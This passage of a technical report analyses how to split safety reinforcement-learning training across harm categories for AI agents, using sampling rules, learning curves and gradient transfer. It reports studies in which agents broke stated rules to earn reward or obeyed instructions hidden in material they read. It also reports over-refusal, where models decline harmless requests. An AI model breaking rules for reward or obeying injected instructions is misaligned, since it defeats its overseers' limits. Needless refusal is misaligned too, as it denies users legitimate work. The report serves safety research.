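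Other work is less encouraging about extrapolation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and the two were often hard to distinguish over the fitted range. Predictions to nearly twice the compute used for fitting were reliable for mathematics, which the models had trained on, but less so for coding and planning, and single benchmarks were noisier than their average. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds that identifying the ceiling requires a run long enough to approach it. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) did predict results at up to 100 times the compute in two game environments, but found Elo ratings, as used for chess players, much more predictable than average scores.

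Most public curves for safety training come from chatbots. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained a small model on between 100 and 63,094 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Harmful compliance generally fell as the number of pairs grew, and a filtered set of pairs gave lower rates than the same number of unfiltered ones. So *a* depends on the quality of the tasks as well as on the category. Guan and colleagues ran each of the larger sizes only once. *SAFEPATH* (2025) reports a very different curve, in which eight examples produced a substantial gain and adding more changed little. A category with a curve like that needs only a small quota.

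For agents, 200 held-out test tasks in each of four categories would alone cost $740,000 at the prices in the earlier million-dollar example. Even 200 tasks per category are too few to track a rare harm. To tell a failure rate of 2% from one of 1% with reasonable confidence, the team would need to run about 1,200 independent tasks in that category at each checkpoint. It can reuse the same tasks at every checkpoint and for later models, as long as it never trains on them.

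Loye and colleagues' safety training run made 56,472 rollouts. If each rollout used 100,000 tokens at $15 per million, it would cost $1.50, and a run of that size would cost about $85,000. Varying four categories one at a time, with five sizes for each, would take 20 runs and cost $1.7 million. Slice Tuner has a shortcut that shrinks every category by the same proportion and estimates all the curves from the same few models. That would take five runs and cost at most $420,000, but it can't separate the effect of a category's own tasks from the effect of the other categories' tasks. On the clothing images, the shortcut was 11 to 12 times as fast as the full procedure, and the results were about as good.

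Few teams will spend more on measuring the curves than on training. A cheaper option is to assume all the curves are equally steep, use current failure rates for a, and compare each category's share of the spending with its share of the remaining damage as training goes on. The team could also give one category extra rollouts for a few hundred steps, see whether its failure rate falls faster, and then repeat this for the next category. This test needs no additional runs and would be enough to detect a tenfold difference in how fast two common categories improve. In the infrastructure category, failures are too rare for the test to work without tasks written to provoke them.

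## When training on one category changes another

A training step on payment tasks changes the same parameters that the agent uses when it handles private data or deletes files. The step might make the agent more careful everywhere, or it might undo some earlier training. Nearly every rule so far has assumed instead that each category's variance or learning curve depends only on tasks from that category. Survey statisticians can safely assume this kind of independence, because interviewing a villager about her commute doesn't affect anyone's journey in the city. Rolf and colleagues' model came closest to allowing for effects between categories, but in it data from one group could help another and never hurt it.

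### The effect of one small step

Let g_B be the gradient of the loss in category B, where the loss could be the failure rate. A small change d in the parameters then changes that loss by about g_B · d. A training step on category A changes the parameters by −η g_A, where η is the step size, so the loss in B changes by about

−η × (g_A · g_B)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds the results. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the inner product is positive and a step on A also reduces the loss in B. If they are at right angles, B's loss stays the same, and if they point in opposing directions, it rises. The change in A's own loss is −η times the squared length of g_A, so a small enough step on A always reduces it.

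A team can value a training step on category A by adding up its effects on all the categories, each weighted by that category's share times its severity. The total is −η × (g_A · G), where G is the sum of all the categories' gradients with the same weights. The best category for the next step is therefore the one whose gradient has the largest inner product with G, and the step's effect on that category's own failure rate is only one term in the total.

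Suppose A and B are equally common and equally severe, and a step (which could be a block of many updates) has these effects:

| | Failure rate in A | Failure rate in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step on A | −2.0 points | −1.0 points | −1.5 points |
| Step on B | −0.2 points | −2.4 points | −1.3 points |

A rule that compares only each category's effect on itself would choose B, but a training step on A reduces the average failure rate more. The choice is fairly close, and B becomes the better choice if a failure in B is more than 1.29 times as bad as one in A. B also becomes better once A's effect on itself falls below 1.6 points, assuming the other effects stay the same.

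In this example A helps B five times as much as B helps A, but the formula is symmetric because g_A · g_B doesn't depend on the order. Real training can be asymmetric for several reasons. Training software rescales its steps, so steps on different categories can have different sizes. The steps are also large enough for the gradients to change during a step. And GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so its updates don't exactly follow the gradient of the failure rate.

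Measuring such effects directly takes many tasks. If B's failure rate is about 10%, detecting a one-percentage-point fall with a standard error of half a point takes about 7,200 independent tasks before the training and another 7,200 after it. Gradients are an appealing substitute because the training software already computes them.

### Sampling by gradient similarity

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, used gradients in this way for six reasoning domains: mathematics, code, logic, science, tables and "simulation" (predicting a program's inputs or outputs without running it). They first trained a model on each domain separately, using 1,000 problems per domain. Training on tables raised accuracy on simulation by 14.6 percentage points, compared with only 5.0 for training on mathematics.

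Transfer-Aware Curriculum (TAC) trains on one domain at each step and gives every domain two scores, learnability and transferability. Learnability is the average absolute advantage, which SEC also uses. To measure transferability, TAC takes the gradient for the model's last four layers, compresses it to 4,096 numbers in a way that roughly preserves inner products, and scales the result to length one. It keeps a moving average of these compressed gradients for each domain. Every second step, it calculates the cosine between each pair of averages, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. A domain's transferability, T, is its mean cosine with the other five domains, smoothed over time and rescaled so that the lowest-scoring domain gets about 0 and the highest about 1.

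If L is the learnability, in standard deviations from its recent average, the combined score is

0.2 × L + 0.8 × T

TAC keeps a moving average of this score, Q, and draws each domain with a probability proportional to

exp((Q + 0.2/√(n + 1))/0.85)

where n is the number of times TAC has already drawn the domain. The term with n gives neglected domains a small boost. These settings are fairly gentle. Differences in transferability alone can make one domain at most about 2.6 times as likely as another.

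The next table gives the average accuracy over the six domains from three runs. "Mathematics first" is a hand-designed schedule that trains on mathematics and then on everything else.

| Model | Equal sampling | Mathematics first | SEC | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.8% | 32.0% | 32.1% | 33.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 29.2% | 29.7% | 28.5% | 31.3% |

TAC scored 1.8 and 2.8 points higher than SEC, which uses learnability alone, and added less than 1% to the training time. The 2.8-point gain is partly due to SEC's poor result on the Llama model, where it did worse than equal sampling. By about step 60, SEC was drawing half its samples from science, where the advantages had been large early on. TAC shifted to tables, which had the highest transferability.

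Yang and colleagues also varied the weight on learnability. Accuracy was highest at 0.2 and only slightly lower at 0, but dropped sharply at 1, where TAC becomes SEC. So most of the benefit in these experiments came from the gradient term.

The gradient term may not work for the reason the formula suggests. The cosines were small, mostly between −0.15 and 0.15. Mathematics and code had negative cosines with nearly every other domain, so TAC trained on them less. According to the formula, training on the other domains should also have made the model slightly worse at both. Yet the Llama model scored 46.9% on a mathematics benchmark with TAC, compared with 41.9% with equal sampling. Yang and colleagues think that training on the other domains improved problem-solving in general, in a way that the gradients at any one step don't capture.

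TAC's mean cosine counts every other domain equally, so a category that helps four others a little and badly hurts a fifth can still score well. A safety team would have to change at least this, and weighting each cosine by share times severity would help. Rare categories such as infrastructure would still be a problem, because most steps would contain no infrastructure failure and so, with safe-or-unsafe grading, would give no infrastructure gradient to compare with the others.

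### Transfer between agent environments

In *RISED*, Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradient similarity predicts transfer between agent environments. They trained an agent only in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and regularly measured how much its rewards improved there and in three other environments involving databases, household objects and everyday apps. The similarity between WebShop's gradient and another environment's had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the reward improvement in that environment.

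Similarity of behaviour tracked the improvements more closely, with a correlation of 0.60. The researchers had a language model tag each rollout with behaviours from a fixed list, such as revising a plan after a failure, and then compared the counts. The result is somewhat fragile, since it rests on three untrained environments, and the correlation was −0.52 when they counted only desirable behaviours and 0.04 when they counted only undesirable ones. Still, it is a reason not to rely on gradients alone.

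RISED uses the behaviour counts to choose training data. At each step the agent makes eight rollouts on each of 128 tasks, and RISED keeps 64 of the tasks. It goes through the environments in turn, each time picking the task whose behaviours are most typical of the whole batch and least like those of the tasks already picked. Each environment has a fixed quota, so RISED changes which tasks the agent learns from but not the mix of environments. A second component trains the agent to act as it would if it had hints about good behaviour. This provides a training signal even from silent groups, which made up 63% of all groups in one run.

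These changes raised the average success rate over three environments from 48.4% with ordinary GRPO to 54.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 51.6% to 58.5% for a 4-billion-parameter one. But a much simpler rule, which kept the tasks with the most varied rewards in each environment, reached 53.0% and 57.3%. Like Neyman's rule, it favours high variance and ignores transfer. Considering behaviour across environments, together with the hints, therefore added only about one percentage point over this simpler rule.

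Training on one environment at a time can also reduce performance on other tasks. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model on 21 environments at once, including mathematics, code, tool use and safety. This gave stable gains, whereas training on a single environment led to "severe regressions on other benchmarks". NVIDIA gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

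This seems to conflict with the gains Yang and colleagues found from training on one domain, but the two models had different starting points. Their Qwen model began with an average accuracy of 17.8%, so it had little accuracy to lose. NVIDIA's model had already trained on more than seven million worked examples. An agent that is ready for safety training is more like NVIDIA's model, so training it on one harm at a time will probably cause some forgetting.

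That weakens the case for putting all 1,000 tasks in the fast category, which gave the lowest average failure rate only on the assumption that the slow category's rate would stay at 20%. If the slow category's rate rose to 23% without training, the average would be 12.8%, slightly worse than the 12.7% from an even split.

### Transfer from one harm to another

None of these experiments used harm categories. There is less evidence on harms, and much of it comes from imitation learning (training a model to copy good examples) rather than reinforcement learning.

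The most direct test is by Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They started with a 7-billion-parameter chat model that gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests, and trained copies on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. For some copies the safety examples covered many harms, and for others they covered only harassment or only illegal acts. The researchers removed any harassment examples that touched on chemical or biological weapons, and checked that the illegal-acts examples contained no misinformation, so that they could test transfer to those harms.

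Training on one harm made the models safer in general and on a harm left out of their training. Even the least successful of these models gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. Models trained on many harms were safer still.

*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) suggests why transfer might be partial. It found that models have a general harm signal and also a signal specific to each category, which can trigger refusals even after its overlap with the general signal is removed. Training could strengthen the general signal for every category while leaving some of the category-specific signals unchanged. The study covered three models of similar size, and the effect on refusals varied between them.

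For agents, *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) prepared a defence using 55 file-system tasks and tested it on eight other kinds of tool, including databases and a command line. The success rate of attacks fell from 41–63%, depending on the model, to 0–7%. The defence transferred well between tools, but this is not quite the same as transfer between harms, because destroying records belongs to the same harm category whether an agent does it through a file system or a database.

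*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) describes the training most similar to the kind this report covers. Shen used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter agent on tasks where breaking a stated rule earned a higher task reward than any permitted strategy. One version trained on the task reward alone, while another lost a point if it broke a rule at any time during the rollout, even if it later corrected the violation.

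The penalty's effect carried over to different rules. Shen trained both versions on repairing software and reporting honestly on the repairs, then tested them on allocating limited resources. The version without the penalty broke the rules profitably in 45.2% of attempts, and the version with it did so in 27.4%. In another experiment, both versions trained on resource limits and were then tested on software releases whose approval requirements changed partway through. The version without the penalty finished the job without breaking a rule in 53.1% of attempts, and the version with it did so in 89.1%.

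These comparisons may overstate how much caution transfers, because training on the task reward alone also teaches agents to break rules. In one resource task, it raised the share of attempts with a violation from 27.1% to 75.0%. Part of the gap on new tasks could therefore come from rule-breaking that the penalty kept agents from learning. This gives developers a reason to add safety checks to ordinary tasks too, since training for usefulness can raise failure rates in the harm categories.

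Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, are more pessimistic. They trained agents to copy either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, in settings that included flying a simulated quadcopter and managing customer records. The agents copied both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they copied the safe teacher considerably less accurately. They also prove, for a simple class of control problems, that a small change in the task can require a much larger change in behaviour when the agent has to be safe. If that holds more widely, a team can't assume that safe behaviour will generalize to new tasks as well as skill does.

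This evidence supports expecting some transfer between harm categories, but it doesn't justify leaving a severe category without its own tasks. It also doesn't show which category helps the others most, so it is too early to shift the mix towards one category for that reason.

### Why harmless requests need their own category

Negative transfer is easy to predict when a harmless request requires the same tools as a harmful one, as with deleting last month's temporary files and destroying customer records. A training step that makes the agent less likely to destroy the records will tend to make it less likely to delete the temporary files, which it should do. The gradients for the two requests then have a negative inner product.

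Suppose a training step reduces the rate of destructive actions by 2.0 points but raises the refusal rate on similar harmless requests by 0.5 points. If a needless refusal is a tenth as bad as a destructive action, the step does more harm than good when the harmless requests are more than 40 times as common as the requests that risk a destructive action. This is probably true for many agents, because most people who ask an agent to delete a file have a good reason.

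A team that trains and tests only on harms would miss this. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) points out that a safety benchmark alone can't distinguish a model that refuses everything from one that refuses selectively. The harm scores in Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment have the same limitation.

Needless refusal is easier to detect when harmless requests form their own category than when they are mixed into each harm category. Suppose half the deletion tasks are harmless and half call for restraint. An agent that refuses every task fails on half of them, and so does an agent that deletes whatever it is asked to. Both have a failure rate of 50% and an S of 0.50, so Neyman's rule treats them identically, although they need opposite training. Separate categories would distinguish them, because the first agent fails only on the harmless tasks and the second only on those that call for restraint.

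NVIDIA does something like this, with one safety environment that rewards the model for resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers and another that aims to reduce excessive refusals on safety-related prompts. Loye and colleagues also included harmless tasks to preserve helpfulness, but these involved no sensitive information or high stakes. Such tasks should expose an agent that has stopped using its tools, but may miss one that refuses every payment or deletion.

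Shen's experiments include a closer match. The agent does the same job under a tight limit on its use of an outside service and under a looser one, so an action that breaks the first limit can be allowed under the second. The agent trained with the penalty broke the tight limit in 8.3% of attempts, compared with 75.0% for the agent trained on the task reward alone. Under the looser limit, it still made permitted use of the extra allowance in 93.8% of attempts, compared with 100% for the other agent. So this agent learned to follow the limit in force, with little loss of useful work. A safety team could build similar pairs, such as a payment to an approved supplier and the same payment to an unapproved one.

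Harmless requests also need a minimum quota. If the agent never refuses them at the start, Neyman's rule gives them no rollouts, however common they are. A rule that follows learning progress could sample them less just as refusals rose. A quota won't add much to the updates while refusals are rare, but about 60 harmless rollouts per step would usually reveal a 5% refusal rate within one step.

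## How published safety training sets its mix

No team is known to have set its training mix of harms by Neyman's rule, but several have described how they chose theirs. Some of their choices resemble one of the rules or make sense only with a particular severity weight.

### A fixed 5% for safety

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team trained Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. They trained one copy for coding and other agentic work and another, the "alignment" copy, for safety, accuracy and helpfulness. They then trained the final model to imitate both, a step called distillation.

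Safety tasks made up a fixed 5% of the alignment copy's reinforcement-learning mix. They covered every harm category in the company's policy, with five harmful tasks for each harmless one, and the team dropped tasks that the model already handled reliably. Most were single requests. The rest were longer conversations, jailbreaks and agentic tasks, such as resisting instructions hidden in material the agent reads. If training drew every safety task equally often, these three kinds together got less than 2.5% of the whole mix, and harmless safety tasks got about 0.8%.

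During reinforcement learning, the model's rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests rose by 8.3%, and its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Distillation then partly reversed both changes, lowering the first rate by 4.4% and raising the second by 9.9%. These are relative changes on a test of conversations, and Reflection AI saw the same pattern in earlier versions. The released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. If each change is relative to the stage before, the rates at each stage were roughly as follows.

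| | Before reinforcement learning | After it | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused or redirected | 86% | 93% | 89% |
| Harmless requests answered | 83% | 74% | 82% |

Reinforcement learning therefore halved the rate of harmful answers, from 14% to 7%, while needless refusals rose from 17% to 26%.

The published mix had five harmful tasks for each harmless one, so harmless tasks got 17% of the draws. If both kinds of request counted equally, Neyman's rule would have given harmless tasks 52% of the draws at the start and 63% at the end. The learning-curve check, which compares each category's share of training resources with its share of the remaining damage, also supports using more harmless tasks. Even if harmful requests counted five times as much as harmless ones, needless refusals would account for 42% of the damage left after reinforcement learning.

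A large enough severity weight could still justify the ratio. Unless the team reweighted the results to correct for the ratio, harmful tasks made up five sixths of the safety objective. If harmless requests that look risky are ten times as common as harmful ones, this amounts to treating one harmful answer as 50 times as bad as one needless refusal. That weight could be reasonable, but it is harder to judge because the team didn't state it.

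The ratio also leaves out some of the training that encouraged helpfulness. Much of the other 95% of the mix was ordinary requests, and one of the rewards there penalised unwarranted refusals. The model still became less willing to answer harmless requests, which suggests that ordinary helpfulness training doesn't fully replace harmless tasks that resemble harmful ones.

Dropping mastered tasks may have contributed, because once a team removes a harmless request that the model always answers, the team can't tell from the remaining safety tasks if the model starts refusing it. Returning a small random sample of the dropped tasks to the mix would let the team detect such refusals.

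The same mix can also affect models differently. When Reflection AI increased the alignment copy from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or the recipe, needless refusals fell by 48.7% in relative terms, and the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. A team that tunes its ratio on a small model may therefore need to retune it on the large one.

### Pass-rate filters

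Developers also commonly drop mastered tasks when training for capabilities. One of the people Barber and Denain interviewed said that a developer might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Several wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts.

The lower limit is a crude variance rule, since more groups contain no successes, and so give no training signal, as a task's success rate falls. At a success rate of 2.5%, the standard deviation S is 0.16, and 80% of groups of 64 still contain both successes and failures.

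Variance alone can't explain the upper limit of 70%. S is the same at 97.5% as at 2.5%, so a rule based only on variance would keep tasks up to 97.5%. At 70%, S is 0.46, close to its maximum of 0.50. Discarding tasks above 70% makes more sense under a learning-curve rule, because the model has fewer failures left to fix on them and harder tasks may teach it more.

A safety team shouldn't copy the 70% threshold, because it would remove the typical task in all four of the invented agent's categories. The threshold should depend on severity. If a 30% failure rate is acceptable for payments, the equivalent for infrastructure, with a severity weight of 1,000, is 0.03%. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 10,000 rollouts without a failure, so the team would have to apply the threshold to the whole category rather than to each task.

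Reflection AI filtered one set of factual questions more carefully. It sampled 16 answers to each question, discarded questions whose answers all got the same score, sorted the rest into five bands by average score, and drew equally from each band. If answers are scored right or wrong and the bands are equally important, Neyman's rule would give each outermost band about 15% of the draws and the middle band about 25%. Drawing equally raises the variance by less than 5% compared with Neyman's rule, so there is little reason to do anything more complicated. A safety team could use the same bands within each harm category.

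### Variance as a forecast of progress

Reflection AI also reports some of the best evidence that variance is related to learning. Its researchers derived an equation for how fast GRPO should raise the average reward, R:

dR/dt = kσ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of rollouts, and k is a constant that depends on the training recipe. They estimated k from one run, then used σ at the start of training to predict how much each part of the reward would improve in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. Predictions based only on the highest score the model could reach with repeated attempts had a correlation of 0.46.

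If this equation held for harm categories, Neyman's product WvS, with the spread within groups σ as S, would also measure the value of giving a category one more update. A category that got a share m of the updates would see its reward rise at the rate kmσ, so the expected damage would fall at the rate k Σ mWvσ. This sum is linear in m, so the best choice is to give every update to the category with the largest product, whereas Neyman's rule divides the updates in proportion to the products. For the invented agent, with severity weights of 1, 3, 10 and 1,000 and very large groups, all the training would go to infrastructure until its failure rate had fallen from 2% to about 0.13%. Destructive actions would then start to get a share.

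A correlation of 0.79 leaves more than a third of the variation in gains unexplained. The parts of the reward covered qualities such as accuracy and following instructions, not separate kinds of harm. With a single k, the equation also implies that two categories with the same spread improve equally fast, so it would not account for the difference between the fast and slow categories that both started at a 20% failure rate.

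### How filtering can unbalance an even design

Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, started from an even design. They wanted to train agents to resist instructions that an attacker has hidden in content the agents read, such as an email or a database record. They had a language model write the environments, kept 60 for training, and created five tasks in each. Applying six styles of attack to each of the 300 tasks gave 1,800 candidates, 300 for each style and 30 for each environment.

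They then removed invalid candidates and attacks that the agent would never come across while doing the task. This left 1,040, of which they used 329 for reinforcement learning and 711 for supervised training.

The filter is sensible because an attack that the agent never reads can't cause a failure. But the remaining candidates may no longer be evenly divided among the attack styles. If 240 candidates remained for each of three styles and about 107 for each of the other three, the first three would supply 69% of the data instead of half.

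The environments are probably more likely to become unbalanced, since whether an agent reads a hidden instruction depends mainly on where the instruction is. The 60 environments include a banking database and a music streaming service. If 8 of the 30 banking candidates and 26 of the 30 music candidates survived, the agent would practice resisting attacks more than three times as often in the music service as in the banking database. An earlier filter had already reduced 140 candidate environments to 60 by keeping only those where an attack could be hidden in a place that a task would reach.

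A team can prevent this by counting the tasks left in each category and building replacements until every category meets its quota. Replacements are cheap, at the reported cost of about five cents per attack in Mou and colleagues' work. The team could also draw tasks from the depleted categories more often, but repeating a few tasks adds less variety than building new ones.

Neyman's rule would have changed the even split across attack styles very little. Before this training, the attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B between 12% and 54% of the time, depending on the style. If the styles are equally common and each attack either succeeds or fails, the rule gives each style between 12% and 19% of the sample and reduces the variance by about 2% compared with an even split. For GPT-5, which resisted the simplest style 99% of the time, the rule would cut that style's share to 4%.

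The exact mix of styles may not matter much. In one experiment, Mou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on three styles of attack. Training in environments without attacks reduced the attacks' success rate from 37.2% to 28.8%. Training on three other styles instead reduced it to 26.9%, and training on all six reduced it to 25.5%. Adding the tested styles to the other three therefore lowered the rate by only 1.4 percentage points.

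The reward also contains a severity judgement, because it subtracts the agent's success at the attacker's task from its success at the user's. An agent that completes both tasks scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as an agent that does nothing. The reward therefore penalizes obeying the attacker only as much as failing the user, which seems too lenient if the attacker wants the customer database.

### A grid of categories and failure patterns

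Loye and colleagues chose their tasks from a grid that crosses ten risk categories with six patterns for how the failure arises, such as choosing the wrong tool or giving a tool dangerous input. To create a risky task, they sampled a category and a subtype of one of the patterns, picked suitable tools, and had GPT-5.1 write the task. An even spread would put about 37 of their 2,235 risky tasks in each of the 60 cells.

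The sampling method determines whether such a grid gives its patterns equal weight. The six patterns have 30 subtypes, including six under tool use and four under policy failures. Drawing subtypes with equal probability would give tool use 20% of the tasks and policy failures 13%, while drawing the pattern first would give every pattern 17%.

Loye and colleagues also sometimes left the category blank so that the pattern could lead to harms they hadn't specified. This adds variety, but a team that does it should label the finished tasks and count them again before setting the mix.

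The dataset has 2,000 harmful tasks and 118 harmless ones, a ratio of 17 to 1. It also has 235 "sensitive" tasks, which are legitimate requests in risky areas that the agent must carry out carefully. These are closer to the harmless lookalikes that expose needless refusals. Counting them as harmless lowers the ratio to 5.7 to 1, similar to Beam's.

The scoring uses different weights for each type of task. For example, tool use counts most in harmful tasks and helpfulness counts most in harmless ones. These weights affect which rollouts count as good within a task, but they can't make one task more important than another, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. If a team multiplied every score on an infrastructure task by 1,000, the standard deviation would also grow by a factor of 1,000, and the advantages would stay the same. A category's severity weight only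 has an effect in GRPO if it changes how often the team draws that category's tasks or multiplies the advantages after GRPO calculates them.

### More weight for the weaker class

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the advantages. Its model is a guard that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks unsafe ones, so it deals with two classes, safe and unsafe, instead of several harm categories. After supervised training, it allowed 69% of safe actions and blocked 91% of unsafe ones.

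The paper's method, Balance-GRPO, leaves the sampling of tasks unchanged and multiplies each advantage by two factors. One gives more weight to the class with fewer examples in the batch, and the other gives more weight to the class with lower accuracy, adjusting with each batch as the gap between the classes changes. The next table compares Balance-GRPO with simpler methods. Its last column, calculated for this report, shows the share that Neyman's rule would give to safe actions at the accuracies shown if the two classes counted equally.

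| | Safe actions allowed | Unsafe actions blocked | Neyman share for safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.3% | 91.1% | 62% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 75.3% | 88.3% | 57% |
| 70% of examples safe | 84.5% | 76.2% | 46% |
| Fixed weights, 1.5 to 0.5 | 85.4% | 77.5% | 46% |
| Balance-GRPO | 78.4% | 86.4% | 55% |

The 70% share of safe examples was fairly close to Neyman's split at the start. But it stayed at 70% after the guard had become better at recognising safe actions than unsafe ones, when Neyman's rule would have given safe actions less than half of the examples. The fixed weights overshot in the same way, which shows that an allocation can do harm if nobody updates it.

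All three balancing methods had a gap of about eight percentage points between the classes, so the gap can't show which is best. Compared with the 70% mix, Balance-GRPO blocks 6.1 points more of the safe actions and misses 10.2 points fewer of the unsafe ones. If an agent proposes 100 safe actions for every unsafe one, Balance-GRPO is the better choice only if missing an unsafe action is more than 60 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Balance-GRPO has a setting for the target gap, which a team could use to express such a preference.

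On the AgentDojo benchmark, training the guard with Balance-GRPO instead of ordinary GRPO also raised the protected agent's score on legitimate tasks from 85.3% to 90.7%, while the success rate of attacks rose from 0.9% to 1.2%.

### Which inputs are missing

These teams use failure rates more than any other input. Reflection AI uses them to drop tasks, and Zheng and colleagues use them to set weights. Mou and colleagues measured failure rates for each style of attack but kept the even design.

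None of the teams appears to have set its mix by each category's share of real use. The data may not be hard to get, since Reflection AI took prompts for ordinary conversations from WildChat, a collection of real user queries, and a developer could count the risky requests in its own logs. Without these shares, nobody can tell whether a five-to-one ratio in the mix reflects a severity weight of 5 or 500.

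Severity affects the mix only indirectly, through ratios and rewards. Reflection AI's main safety scores are averages over harm categories, which in effect gives each category the same product of share and severity. Cost has almost no visible effect either, but this probably matters less. When a language model writes all the tasks, they are likely to cost about the same in every category, and if costs are equal, the cost-weighted rule gives the same split as Neyman's.

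The closest published test of Neyman's rule concerns evaluation rather than training. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) examines which prompts a developer should label when deciding on a model update. Neyman's rule fails there because it labels some prompts too rarely. In one limiting case, it never labels the prompts on which an automated judge is certain, even though some of them carry a possible downside. The best design labels them at a minimum rate that rises with the downside. An even mixture of Neyman's rule and uniform sampling also guarantees a minimum rate, but it can need nearly twice as many draws. A similar minimum would suit the tasks that safety teams now drop, with a higher rate for a mastered infrastructure task than for a mastered payment task.
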